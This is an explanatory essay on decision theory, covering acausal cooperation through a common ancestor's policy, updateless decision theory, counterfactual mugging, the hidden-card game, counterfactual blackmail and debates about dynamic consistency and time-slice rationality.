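# Acausal cooperation through a common ancestor that sets its descendants' policies

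## What does it mean to cooperate through a common ancestor?

Acausal cooperation is cooperation between agents that have no causal effect on each other. Decision theory, the study of what a rational agent should choose, has several accounts of how this could work. In one, the agents all come from a single earlier agent or design. This common ancestor sets, or could have set, a policy for how each descendant behaves, and the descendants cooperate by following that policy.

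In an invented example, a sender dispatches two envoys, one to a northern city to buy grain and one to a southern city to free prisoners. Some of the prisoners are held in the northern city, and some of the grain is stored in the southern one. An envoy who works only on his own mission achieves 10 units of it, but by giving up 2 of those units he can add 5 to the other's mission. If neither helps the other, each mission ends at 10. If both help, each ends at 13. If only one helps, his own mission ends at 8 and the other's at 15. Before they leave, the sender gives both envoys the same sealed instructions: an envoy in the north should do what he can for the prisoners, and an envoy in the south should do what he can for the grain. The envoys then leave and are permanently out of contact.

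Part of this is ordinary causation. The sender writes the sheet, each envoy reads it, and reading it makes him help. The acausal part is between the envoys. When the northern envoy helps, prisoners leave the northern jail, which benefits the southern envoy's mission. But nothing that happens at the jail reaches the southern envoy or changes what he does, and he may never learn of the help.

So far there is nothing to argue about, provided that the envoys obey. Now suppose that the sender was in a hurry and handed over no envelopes, and that each envoy cares only about his own mission. Either of them can do the sums and work out what the sheet would have said. But nobody wrote it, so neither has an order to follow. The northern envoy can see that helping costs him 2 units of grain and that the southern envoy will act no differently for it. The southern envoy can see the same about himself.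 If both stop there, each mission ends at 10, and if both act on the unwritten sheet, each ends at 13. Decision theorists disagree about whether that gives either envoy, alone in his city, a reason to help. (The stipulation about what the envoys care about matters. If both simply wanted what the sender wants, giving up 2 to gain 5 would be an easy choice with or without a sheet.)

### Choosing a rule before, choosing an act after

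The sender's sheet is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every observation an agent might make. She chose it using her prior, the probabilities she held before the envoys parted. Judging something ex ante means judging it from that standpoint. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) frame this as asking what the agent would have wanted to commit to at some earlier, possibly hypothetical, point. Let P(w) be the prior probability that the world is in state w, and let U(w, π) be the value of the outcome if the agents follow policy π in that state. The best policy ex ante is the π that maximizes the sum of P(w) × U(w, π) over all states.

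An agent is updateless if it acts on that policy even after learning how things turned out. An updateful agent chooses whatever act looks best given everything it now knows. The two act differently in a variant of the illustration. Suppose that only one of the cities offers a chance to help, and that the sender thinks north and south equally likely. Under a rule of helping, each mission has an even chance of losing 2 or gaining 5, for an expected gain of 1.5, so even a sender who cared about only one mission would write that rule. Now suppose the northern envoy arrives and finds that he is the one who can help. If he is updateful, he refuses, because he now knows that his mission would lose 2 by helping. If he is updateless, he helps, because the rule was worth having under the prior and he still acts on the prior.

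Wei Dai developed this idea into updateless decision theory. According to the entry *Updateless Decision Theory* on the forum LessWrong, the optimal agent is the one whose policy is best when judged by its prior beliefs. Such an agent behaves as if it had already made every commitment it would have liked to make, without having to think of them all in advance.

Despite the name, an updateless envoy still uses what he observes, since he has to notice which city he is in to know which line of the sheet applies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the two originators of functional decision theory (described below), makes this point in a comment on the forum post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. He writes that for an updateless agent, learning means reacting to new information in the way one's past self would have wanted in that branch. The observation determines which line of the policy applies,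 but not whether the policy was a good one.

Arbital's *Updateless decision theories*, an entry in an online reference work, notes that choosing a policy beforehand and choosing an act after updating lead to identical behaviour in normal problems. They can differ when an agent's payoff depends on what it would do on observations other than the ones it actually gets. In the one-city variant, what the northern mission can expect ex ante depends partly on what the southern envoy would do if the chance fell to him. If each mission had depended only on its own envoy's conduct in his own city, the sender could have written "use your judgement" and done just as well.

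### Effects, news and procedures

Three theories of choice differ on what the envoys should do. Causal decision theory (CDT) holds that one should choose the act with the best expected effects. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe calculating these effects on a causal diagram by cutting the links from the act's causes to the act, setting the act directly, and tracing what follows. For an envoy without an envelope, one of the cut links leads back to the sender, so the calculation holds the other envoy's conduct fixed, and helping leaves the envoy 2 units worse off whatever the other does.

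According to evidential decision theory (EDT), one should choose the act that it would be the best news to learn one had done. An envoy who thinks that his counterpart reasons much as he does can take his own helping as evidence that the other helps too. On the figures above, helping is the better news whenever he thinks the chance that their choices match is above 70 per cent. The classic complaint, which Soares and Fallenstein quote from the philosopher David Lewis, is that EDT amounts to "an irrational policy of managing the news".

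Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. If both envoys run the same procedure, they face a single choice between 13 each and 10 each.

The dispute between CDT and EDT is separate from the one between updateful and updateless choice, though much informal writing conflates them. The two versions of the illustration show the difference. When both cities offer a chance to help, an updateful envoy who follows EDT may well help, since his act is evidence about the other envoy's. When only one city does, the same envoy refuses, because he knows that the chance is his and that his counterpart has nothing to decide, so helping would not be evidence that anyone else helps. The forum post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* makes the same distinction, with CDT against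 EDT on one dimension and updateless against updateful on another.

That post also suggests that the second dimension concerns cooperation with past selves rather than rational choice. On its account, people who follow a policy without being bound to it are doing what their past selves would have committed them to. Others have tried a similar reconciliation, saying that updateless theories assess policies while CDT and EDT assess acts, so the two sides answer different questions. *Coherent Care*, another forum post, argues against this. The envoy's position suggests why the reconciliation is unsatisfying. Even if he agrees that helping was the best policy and that refusing is the best act, he still has to choose whether to help.

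### Who the ancestor can be

The sender is a designer who shapes several agents but is not one of them. A programmer who writes one algorithm and installs it on two machines is in the same position. Designers can have aims that their descendants lack, and they usually know that they are setting policy for more than one agent.

An earlier self is a closer kind of common ancestor. A woman about to learn the result of a coin toss is the common ancestor of the woman who will see heads and the woman who would see tails. Either later self can remember what the earlier one wanted and will probably still want most of it. But if the earlier self never thought about the case, her descendants have to infer her policy, just as the envoys without envelopes do.

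The common ancestor can also be hypothetical. We can take what an agent knows, remove whatever would tell it which branch or place it is in, and ask what someone with the remaining knowledge would choose. No one need ever have been in that position, and Cooper and colleagues allow the earlier point to be hypothetical in this way. Such an ancestor made no promise and gave no order, so there is little basis for appealing to loyalty. Its only beliefs and wishes are the ones its descendants give it, so what it "would have settled" is more open to dispute than the wishes of a sender who could have been asked.

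Any of these ancestors must come before the split, the point after which the agents can no longer affect each other, and not just before they act. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a designer writing an algorithm that will face a perfect copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma (a game in which each player gains by defecting, yet both do better if both cooperate). The designer should not build it to follow CDT. But someone who can reprogram one of the agents after the copying and before it acts should make that agent defect. The same holds for the sender. While the common sheet is still on her desk, she wants both envoys to help. But if the southern envoy has already left, she has come to care only about grain, and she can still reopen the northern envelope, she will strike out the line about prisoners.

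Cooper and colleagues add an example with an earlier self, based on Newcomb's problem. A predictor has put $1,000,000 into an opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would also take a transparent box holding $1,000. Committing early to taking only the opaque box looks best, but if the predictor worked from the agent's DNA at birth, the prediction has already been made at every later moment of the agent's life, and a planner who follows CDT will still plan to take both boxes. The paper itself evaluates policies as EDT does, which makes taking only the opaque box best ex ante. So "what my earlier self would have chosen" is not well defined until someone specifies which earlier self and which decision theory she used.

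### What keeps the descendants apart

The envoys are separated by distance. Both exist, and each can be confident that the other does. Their cooperation is acausal only because there is no channel between them.

Separation by branch is stranger because the other self may not exist anywhere. If the coin lands heads, the self who would have seen tails is a counterfactual self. An act in the heads branch cannot benefit her in the direct way that freeing prisoners in the north benefits a mission based in the south. Something else has to link the two branches, such as the predictor in the problem called counterfactual mugging, who pays a person after one result of a coin toss only if that person would have paid after the other.

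A person's earlier self can usually affect their later self, by leaving it memories, notes and debts, but not the reverse. When memory fails, the earlier self loses much of this influence. Cooper and colleagues imagine a prisoner, Theodora, who must decide whether to testify against her twin. She takes a drug that stops her forming new memories, then wakes twice to face the same decision. Testifying either time incriminates the twin, and she can't pass word of her choice from one waking to the other. Game theorists call this imperfect recall. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) remarks that notions of equilibrium, normally used for games between several players, arise here with only one, intuitively because that player finds it harder to coordinate with what it does at other times.

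At each waking, the agent could judge its act by what it can expect from then on, or by the act's effect on the value of the whole game as assessed at the start. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) argues that the second standpoint, called ex ante, suits AI agents and teams better, even though the agent controls only its present move. The argument is persuasive for a team, whose members share one measure of success, and it carries over to envoys who want what the sender wants. It is much less clear whether it carries over to envoys with their own missions, since they are not all trying to raise the same value.

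### Trade between strangers

In acausal trade, two agents each do something the other wants because each expects the other to do the same, although no message, payment or punishment can pass between them. The agents need not be related or even similar. They might have quite different goals and live in regions of the universe that no signal can connect. Each must then estimate how likely it is that a suitable partner exists, what that partner would want, and whether the partner can predict its behaviour well enough to reciprocate. If an agent gets any of these wrong, it gives something up for nothing.

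A common ancestor removes much of the need to guess and bargain. The northern envoy does not have to guess whether a southern envoy exists or what his mission is, since the same person sent them both. Nor do the two have to negotiate, without communicating, how much help each should give in return for the other's, because the sender's policy sets the terms. An envoy who can reconstruct her reasoning has a good idea of what his counterpart will reconstruct. However, each envoy can cooperate in this way only with others she sent.

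The boundary between the two kinds of cooperation is less firm than the examples make it look. Two unrelated agents could each imagine not knowing which of the two it was, and then act on the policy it would choose in that state of knowledge. They would then have a hypothetical common ancestor, but each would again have to guess about a stranger, this time whether the other had imagined the same ancestor.

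## How can one policy make selves in different branches help each other?

In counterfactual mugging, what the self who sees a coin land heads would do determines what the self who sees tails receives. An honest predictor that can work out what a person would do in a situation that never arises tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks a woman for $100. On tails, it gives her $1,000, but only if she would have paid the $100 on heads. She learns of the arrangement after the toss, when the predictor tells her that the coin landed heads and asks for the money.

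Vladimir Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, posed the problem with a $10,000 prize and the two sides of the coin swapped. He ruled out the obvious reasons for paying. The person will never meet the predictor again, and handing over the money changes nothing else in reality. The coin also lands the same way in nearly all the worlds of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, so she can't justify paying by saying that another copy of her is collecting the prize.

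On heads, then, paying costs her $100 and brings her nothing. Before the toss the sums look different:

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Value ex ante |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | −$100 | +$1,000 | 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $450 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The $450 is an average over the two branches, so neither self receives that amount. The tails-self collects $1,000 because she would have paid if the coin had landed heads, but only the heads-self actually pays.

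The help becomes mutual if the predictor asks for $100 however the coin lands, and then pays the woman $1,000 if she would also have paid on the other result. A woman who would pay on both results ends up $900 ahead either way, and one who would refuse on both gets nothing. This is like the case of the two envoys who each have a chance to help, whereas Nesov's problem is like the variant in which only one of them does.

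A commenter under Nesov's post compared the problem to an ordinary debt. While you are out, your neighbour Bob spends $100 on your behalf on one of the last two tickets in a lottery with a $10,000 prize. The ticket loses, and he asks you to repay him. Most people would probably do so. Other commenters replied that you have a long relationship with Bob and want him to do such things again. Bob might also have handed over a winning ticket to someone who wouldn't have repaid him for a losing one. In the mugging, there are no future dealings to protect, and the person gets the prize only if they would have paid in the losing branch.

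If she had known of the deal in advance, she could have bound herself to pay. Nesov suggests a contract with a third party under which she loses $1,000 if she refuses. The entry *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that followers of CDT and EDT refuse the predictor when it asks, although they would see the value of agreeing beforehand. But she hears of the deal after the coin has landed, which is too late for a contract, so only the way she reasons can make her pay.

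### From acts to policies

It is easier to say informally that she should decide as if she had not seen the coin than to turn this into a general method. In July 2009, Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* described a theory that dealt with Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma, then listed problems it could not solve. One was the mugging, with stakes of $1,000 and $1,000,000. He thought that an agent expecting many such offers would rewrite itself to say yes. "But I don't have a general theory which replies 'Yes'," he wrote. By the time the agent faces the question, it already knows that it will not get the million. He had no formal account of how an agent in one state of knowledge could follow the choice it would make in another.

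Wei Dai supplied one the next month in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), presenting his proposal as a synthesis of ideas from the forum and some of his own. The *Timeline of decision theory* dates the post to 13 August 2009 and notes that it did not yet use the name "updateless decision theory". Dai treats the agent as an algorithm, S, that takes everything it remembers and senses as input and returns an output. The world is a program that runs S at certain points. Dai writes the mugging as a short program that runs S once for each side of the coin and gives each run a weight of one half. When S receives the input that includes a request for money, it compares the results of paying and refusing across both runs, without setting the weight of the run where the coin lands the other way to zero.

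Parts of this idea were older. Soares and Fallenstein credit David Gauthier with advocating the choice of whole policies in 1994, and Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne with applying the idea to an infinite decision problem in 2004. According to a comment under Nesov's post, Joshua Von Korff had devised a case like the mugging by 2007.

Dai later improved his theory, and *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) sets out both versions formally. The first version, UDT1, receives an input and looks for the best output for that input. The second, UDT1.1, first works out the expected value of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs and chooses the best mapping, then looks up the output for the input it has received. The change matters when descendants have to act differently. Suppose a sender has two envoys in different cities and needs one to take the coast road and the other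 the mountain road, in either order. If each envoy asks only what is best for someone in his own city, both may choose the coast. Choosing a whole mapping from cities to roads assigns one envoy to each road.

A mapping of this kind is a policy, and the rule for choosing one is the same as for the sender's sheet. Weighting each branch by its prior probability, the agent picks the policy π that maximizes

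V(π) = Σ P(w) × u(w, π), summed over all branches w.

The value u(w, π) depends on the whole policy, not just on what the agent does in w. In the mugging, the woman does nothing on tails, but u(tails, π) is either $1,000 or $0 depending on what π assigns to heads.

After seeing heads, an updateful woman raises the probability of heads to 1 and drops tails from the calculation. She then compares −$100 for paying with $0 for refusing, and refuses. An updateless woman has a choice to make in only one situation, so she compares two policies, paying and refusing. She weights each policy's results on heads and tails by one half, and gets $450 for paying and $0 for refusing. She then checks which situation she is in, finds that she has been asked to pay, and pays.

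The formula also shows why the two procedures agree in ordinary problems, where the value in each branch depends only on what the agent does in that branch. If we group the branches by what the agent observes, the sum splits into one part for each observation. Each part is the probability of that observation multiplied by the expected value, given the observation, of the act that π assigns to it. An agent who updates and picks the best act each time maximizes every part, and so follows the best policy. The mugging is different because the tails part of the sum depends on what π assigns to heads.

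Dai gives an example in which his algorithm reproduces ordinary learning. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the algorithm outputs a probability that the next ball is red, and a logarithmic rule scores its predictions. The policy with the best average score over all possible orders of drawing is to output the proportion of red balls among those left: 1/2 at first, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. Updating would give the same numbers, but the algorithm finds them only by comparing policies.

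Soares and Fallenstein say that agents that select policies do better than agents that update, wherever the two procedures differ. An agent that selects policies can always adopt the policy of acting on its updated beliefs if that is best, while an agent that updates cannot always imitate the best policy. "Better" here has to mean better on average according to the prior, because the heads-self who pays is $100 poorer than one who refuses. Whether she has any reason to accept that loss is a separate dispute.

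### How good does the predictor have to be?

A perfect predictor is a lot to assume, but not every predictor that is better than chance would be accurate enough. Let a be the probability that the predictor is right about the woman, whether she would pay or refuse.

If she would pay, she loses $100 on heads and receives $1,000 on tails with probability a, which comes to 500a − 50 dollars ex ante. If she would refuse, she loses nothing on heads. On tails the predictor mistakes her for a payer with probability 1 − a and gives her the prize anyway, which comes to 500(1 − a). Paying is therefore better only if

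0.5 × (2a − 1) × 1,000 > 50,

so a must exceed 55 per cent. With a predictor that is right 52 per cent of the time, the policy of paying is worth $210 and the policy of refusing $240. At 90 per cent the figures are $400 and $50.

More generally, if the payment is c and the prize is R, then a must exceed 1/2 + c/(2R). With Nesov's original stakes the threshold is only 50.5 per cent, which may be why "better than chance" sounds right. Dai states the condition more carefully, requiring that choosing to pay make a prediction of payment more likely "by a sufficiently large margin".

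A predictor's overall accuracy, even if high, can be a misleading guide to whether paying is worthwhile. Suppose that nine people in ten would pay, and that a predictor always predicts payment. It is right 90 per cent of the time, but refusers are just as likely to get the prize as payers, so paying is a waste of money. Paying is worthwhile only if the predictor predicts payment sufficiently more often for payers than for refusers. With a $100 payment and a $1,000 prize, the difference has to be more than ten percentage points.

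The value of the policy also depends on which other predictors the agent might meet. A commenter under Nesov's post imagined a second predictor, No-mega, which rewards people who would have refused to pay the first. Another commenter worked out the best policy for someone who will meet one of the two but does not yet know which. If the prize is ten times the payment, paying the first predictor is the better policy only if the chance of meeting No-mega is below 9/29, or about 31 per cent. An updateless agent must still account for No-mega after meeting the first predictor, because it judges its policy by the prior probabilities. The case for paying therefore depends on how likely each kind of predictor was beforehand. The usual version of the story leaves No-mega out, which amounts to assuming there is no chance of meeting it.

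### The hidden card

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a card game with the same structure as the problems about predictors that toss coins and hand out prizes. The game is easier to take seriously because the other player is only trying to make good guesses.

Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be High or Low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob cannot read her face, but he is good at reasoning about how she behaves. He then states a probability p that the card is High. Alice loses p² dollars whichever card she has, so she wants Bob to think it is Low. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is Low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is High. He does best by stating what he believes, because if he thinks the chance of High is q, his expected loss is (1 − q)p² + q(1 − p)², which is smallest when p equals q.

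Alice plays once and draws Low, though High was equally likely. If her policy is never to show her card, Bob answers 1/2 and she loses 25 cents in either branch. If her policy is to show Low cards, Bob answers 0 when she draws Low, and she loses nothing. But he then takes a hidden card to be High and answers 1, so she loses a dollar when she draws High. Showing Low cards therefore loses her 50 cents on average, twice as much as never showing, even though it saves her 25 cents in the Low branch. In points, with Alice scoring 100 minus 100p² when Bob answers p, never showing earns her 75 for certain, and showing Low cards gives her an even chance of 0 or 100.

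Demski and Garrabrant say the game is equivalent to counterfactual mugging. The Alice with a Low card is in the position of the heads-self. She gives up 25 cents so that the Alice who would have held a High card loses 75 cents less, for an average gain of 0.5 × 75 − 0.5 × 25 = 25 cents.

Showing Low cards only some of the time is still worse for Alice than complete secrecy. Suppose she never shows a High card but shows a Low one with probability s, and Bob knows this. When he sees no card, he should put the chance of High at 1/(2 − s). Alice's average loss is then 1/(2(2 − s)) dollars, which rises from 25 cents when she always hides the card to 50 cents when she always shows a Low one. If she shows Low cards half the time, she loses about 33 cents on average.

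This assumes that Bob's beliefs follow Alice's actual policy. If he believed that she never shows a card, whatever her actual policy, she could show her Low cards, hide her High ones and cut her average loss to 12.5 cents. Similarly, an official might decline to comment on a subject even when she has nothing to hide. Her silence protects her when she does have something to hide only if her listeners have a fair idea of how she behaves when she doesn't.

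### Blackmail

In counterfactual blackmail, an example from Soares and Fallenstein, the best policy is to refuse. An artificial agent has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher obtains its source code and can predict its behaviour perfectly. He has also written a virus that will crash the market, costing him and the agent at least $150 million each, unless the agent wires him $100 million within a day of the virus's release. He will release it only if he is quite sure that the agent will pay.

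Once the virus is out, an agent that follows CDT pays $100 million to avoid losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this, so he releases the virus. If the agent's policy is to refuse, the researcher foresees that too and doesn't release the virus, so the agent loses nothing.

In the mugging, the self who pays may actually exist and lose $100. Here, if the prediction is perfect, the self who would have to refuse and take the larger loss never exists. So the policy changes what the agent observes as well as what it earns. The branches in the formula should therefore describe only what the policy cannot alter, such as the researcher's skill and temperament, with u(w, π) covering whether he makes the threat. If one of the branches were "the virus is out", its probability would depend on the policy.

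If the researcher can make mistakes, he may release the virus against an agent that would refuse to pay. Suppose he releases it whenever he expects payment, and is right about either kind of agent with probability a. An agent that would pay then loses $100 million × a on average, and one that would refuse loses $150 million × (1 − a). Refusing is better if a is above 60 per cent. At 90 per cent accuracy, the average loss is $90 million for an agent that would pay and $15 million for one that would refuse. But one refuser in ten still has the virus released against it, and then loses $50 million more by refusing than it would by paying.

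Selecting policies does not by itself settle every case of this kind. Soares and Fallenstein describe a version called retro blackmail, in which the researcher works from the agent's original source code, and the agent has had a chance to rewrite itself since he took it. Under CDT, the version he studies is causally separate from the current agent, so a policy of refusing now would not affect his prediction. A CDT agent that evaluates whole policies will therefore still pay him. Depending on how it draws the causal diagram, it might even pay up to $49 million to avoid being turned into an agent that refuses.

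The difficulty is in defining u(w, π), which stands for what would happen if the agent had policy π. CDT counts only what the policy would cause. Dai's algorithm also counts what would follow logically, wherever the world runs the same algorithm or an equivalent one. If the algorithm refuses, the version that the researcher is studying refuses too. Soares and Fallenstein treat counting these logical consequences as the second of the two ideas behind updateless decision theory, after policy selection, and they say that nobody has yet found a fully satisfactory way to formalize it.

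A comment under Dai's post proposes a shorter rule for an artificial agent: "do what my creator would want me to do". The agent imagines that its creator had time to write down the best output for every possible input, and it returns the output listed for the input it received. Such an agent pays the predictor, because its creator would have wanted it to when writing the code. The comment also considers two people who each build an AI, knowing that the two AIs will play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against each other. Each person wants their own AI to score well and would prefer that it defect, so under this rule both AIs defect. If one person had built both AIs and wanted both to do well, the same rule would make them cooperate.

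## Why should a self that already knows the outcome keep to the policy?

The woman in counterfactual mugging never promised to pay, and she knows that handing over her $100 will get her nothing. She can agree that the policy of paying was worth $450 before the toss and still ask why that should matter to her now, a question that repeating the calculation does not answer.

Newcomb's problem is easier in this respect. A person who has made no commitment can still take only the opaque box, and the predictor will probably have expected this and put the million inside. She gets the benefit of a commitment by acting as though she had made one. But in the mugging, a heads-self who acts as though she had made no commitment keeps her $100 and loses nothing she could still have had.

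### Undoing one's own plans

One argument for paying appeals to dynamic consistency, the requirement that an agent's later choices carry out the plans it earlier judged best. If the woman had heard about the game before the toss, she would have wanted her heads-self to pay. An updateful heads-self refuses, although her wants have not changed and she has learned only what she knew she might learn. This is odd, because people who plan to take an umbrella if it rains usually take it when they see the rain.

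The inconsistency also leaves the earlier self worse off by her own standards. Before the toss, a woman who expects to refuse would spend up to $450 on a contract forcing her to pay. A woman who could rely on herself to pay would need no contract and could keep the money.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar point about Parfit's hitchhiker, a man dying in the desert. A driver will take him to the city only if the driver can tell that he will pay on arrival. Carlsmith says he would gladly rig a bomb that would blow off his arm if he failed to pay, and wonders why he shouldn't just pay without the bomb.

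Anthony DiGiovanni, who quotes this passage in a blog post criticizing updatelessness, answers with a different scene. The hitchhiker's mother, who values his survival as much as he does, finds him and the driver in the city. The frail, harmless driver demands that she burn $5. Her son is already safe, so it would be strange to ask why she doesn't just burn the money. DiGiovanni thinks the hitchhiker in the city is in much the same position as his mother, because he wants what the hitchhiker in the desert wanted but is a different decision-maker with different information.

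DiGiovanni takes a view called time-slice rationality from the philosopher Brian Hedden. On this view, what it is rational for a person to do at a given moment depends on what she wants and knows at that moment, and her earlier selves are other agents with whom she may need to coordinate. If her act and an earlier self's act together produce a result that both consider worse than one they could have had, two agents produced that result and neither fully controlled it.

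DiGiovanni rejects the objection that the earlier self can simply decide what the later one will do, because an intention does not bind the later self. If an earlier self can bind a later one, by psychological means or any other, she should do so, and then nobody needs updateless decision theory to explain why the later self complies. If the later self still has a choice, the earlier intention does not oblige her, just as one person's support for a social norm does not oblige others to follow it. He accepts that people get themselves to the gym by resolving to go, but he thinks this works because the resolution makes going home less attractive. He doubts that he could make himself feel worse about taking both boxes when he can see the money in them.

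Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, argues instead that a person remains in rational control when she acts on a past decision. The decision seems to have authority over her conduct, but it does not set off a mechanism that takes control of her. This is closer to how people ordinarily experience their decisions, though DiGiovanni can explain much of the same experience. Usually nothing relevant changes between deciding and acting, so the later self would have reached the same decision anyway.

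Even if Ferrero is right, this does not support paying the predictor, because the authority belongs only to decisions that someone has made. The heads-self had never heard of the game and had made no decision about it, so she would have to defer to a decision that she *would* have made.

### When a good plan is worth carrying out

Dynamic consistency is also a less secure principle than it looks. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz calls a plan "choosable" if it would be rational to pick it when choosing a whole plan at once, and "implementable" if, at each step, the agent could rationally choose what the plan prescribes. Whether every choosable plan is implementable depends on the details of the decision theory, even for the agents he considers, who have stable basic desires and receive no relevant information about the world between their choices.

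His example adapts one by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. A player faces Newcomb's problem with an empty transparent box and an opaque box that holds $100 if the predictor expected her to take it alone. Before she sees what is in the opaque box, she must bet on whether the prediction was right. She wins $25 or loses $75 if she bets that it was right, and wins $75 or loses $25 if she bets that it was wrong.

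| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

A player who trusts the predictor will later bet "right". But however many boxes she takes, and whatever the predictor expected, she would have had $50 more if she had reversed both her choice of boxes and her bet. A player who follows CDT can see this in advance and will still bet "right".

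Schwarz defends her in an earlier post, *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*. She controls only one choice at a time, so she should treat her future acts as she would treat another agent's. Two prisoners who both defect would have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could have brought that about alone.

He then lets the player toss a coin to decide how many boxes to take, and assumes that the predictor cannot foresee how it will land. If she could choose a whole plan, she could rationally settle only on tossing the coin and betting "wrong", which is worth $75 on average. If she chooses one step at a time, she can take one box, bet "right" and expect $125. Being able to bind her later self would therefore cost her $50, because the predictor foresees that a player who controls both steps cannot rationally intend to take just one box, and so gives her worse options.

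The $125 depends on Schwarz's preferred form of CDT, which selects the act with the highest expected value among those that would still look best to someone who had chosen them. A more permissive form allows any of those acts. Schwarz shows that under this form, choosable plans are also implementable, except in some odd cases where the agent is unsure what her later self would do.

These results weaken the claim that agents who cannot hold themselves to plans do worse. They do not settle the mugging, because Schwarz leaves out cases in which relevant information arrives between the plan and the act. The heads-self has seen the coin, so anyone who thinks she should keep to the plan needs a further argument that she should not use what she saw, which is the point she disputes.

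### If both selves can pay

A version of the mugging called the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, or symmetric mugging, is meant to supply a stronger argument. The predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and rewards each self if the other would have paid. With a prize of $10,000, someone who would pay on both results ends up with $9,900 either way, and someone who would refuse on both gets nothing.

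In the original mugging, someone who refuses to pay can say that paying would only have helped a self who does not exist. In this version, the refuser herself ends up poorer whichever result occurs, so the payer does better even without averaging over branches.

But the comparison is between a person who pays on both results and one who refuses on both, and the heads-self chooses only what to do on heads. These are her possible winnings:

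| | Tails-self would have paid | Tails-self would have refused |
|---|---|---|
| Heads-self pays | $9,900 | −$100 |
| Heads-self refuses | $10,000 | $0 |

If what the tails-self would have done is already settled, refusing leaves the heads-self $100 better off in either column. Her payment determines only the prize that the tails-self would have received. If she follows CDT, she therefore has no reason to pay after the toss in the symmetric game. She can regret being the sort of person who refuses on tails, but paying on heads will not change that.

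She has a reason to pay if she follows EDT and thinks that her choice is evidence of what she would have done on tails. EDT favours paying if it raises the probability that her tails-self would have paid by more than one percentage point, since 1 per cent of $10,000 is $100. Most people would expect a far stronger link between their responses to two nearly identical requests. FDT gives a similar reason if the same decision procedure determines both responses.

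These are reasons for an updateful agent. She knows that the coin landed heads, cares only about the money she will actually receive, and pays because her choice is evidence about her own prize. In the original mugging there is no prize on heads, so by the same reasoning she should refuse. A commenter under DiGiovanni's post describes a view of this kind, a time-slice version of FDT. Someone who held it would take only the opaque box in the ordinary Newcomb problem, take both boxes if she could see their contents, and refuse the mugger, but she could consistently pay in the symmetric game.

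Defenders of the argument have tried to weaken the link by having the predictor ask for $200 on tails and $100 on heads. The heads-self can no longer assume that her two responses would match simply because the requests are the same. However, someone willing to give up $100 in a game with a $10,000 prize would probably give up $200 too, so her choice on heads is still good evidence of what she would do on tails.

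In the symmetric game, a counterfactual self still matters after a person learns which branch she is in, because what that self would have done can determine how much money she gets. This does not show that she should make sacrifices for that self's benefit.

Evaluating policies instead of acts, which some people take to be the broader lesson, isn't enough to make the heads-self pay in the original mugging. To act as it would ideally have precommitted to act, an agent has to choose a decision rule instead of an act and also stop conditioning on what it has observed, as *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out. If the woman asks which rule is best given that the coin landed heads, the answer is still to refuse.

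A side bet can also turn the $450 average in the original mugging into a certain gain. Before the toss, a woman who will pay if asked could bet $550 at even odds that the coin will land heads. On heads she wins $550 and pays $100, and on tails she receives $1,000 and loses $550, so she ends up with $450 either way. But she has to know about the game before the toss to choose the right stake, and in that case she could have signed a contract instead. The bet doesn't help someone who first hears of the game when the predictor asks for the money.

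### Acting as one would have been willing to be bound

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues for giving the missing contract less weight. He is replying to Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, who hold that some disastrous results don't count against standard decision theory because they befall only agents who cannot bind themselves. In one of their cases, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one. The pieces are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to her, but if she accepts infinitely many, God will expel her from Eden, a loss of 10 units. Each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up 9 units worse off than if she had refused every one. If she could bind herself, she would stop after some finite number.

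Meacham objects that the theory leads Eve to disaster in the situation she is in, even if she would have been all right in a different one where she could bind herself. Pointing to that other situation would be a good excuse if every decision rule led her to disaster in this one, so he constructs a rule that doesn't.

His "cohesive" decision theory tells an agent to do what she would have bound herself to do. Let a comprehensive strategy, S, assign an act to every decision problem the agent might face. Let ic(w : S) be her initial credence, or degree of belief, that the world is w if she follows S, and let iu(w) be the value that she initially gives to w. The best strategy is the one that maximizes

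Σ ic(w : S) × iu(w), summed over all worlds w.

She then does whatever that strategy prescribes for the problem she faces. This requires no earlier plan or special willpower. She is updateless because the strategies are ranked by her initial credences. If she initially gave the coin an even chance, she pays the predictor under the evidential version of the theory.

Several people asked Meacham why the agent's initial credences should have this authority. If they assume that the reasonable act is the one that maximizes expected utility by her current credences, he says, they beg the question against his theory. If they are asking why anyone should believe the theory, he answers that we should believe it to the extent that it gives the intuitively right answers. That may not persuade the heads-self, whose intuition may well be that she should keep the $100. DiGiovanni makes the opposite charge,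 that the case for paying begs the question, because the paying policy maximizes money only from the standpoint of someone who does not know the outcome, and she does know it.

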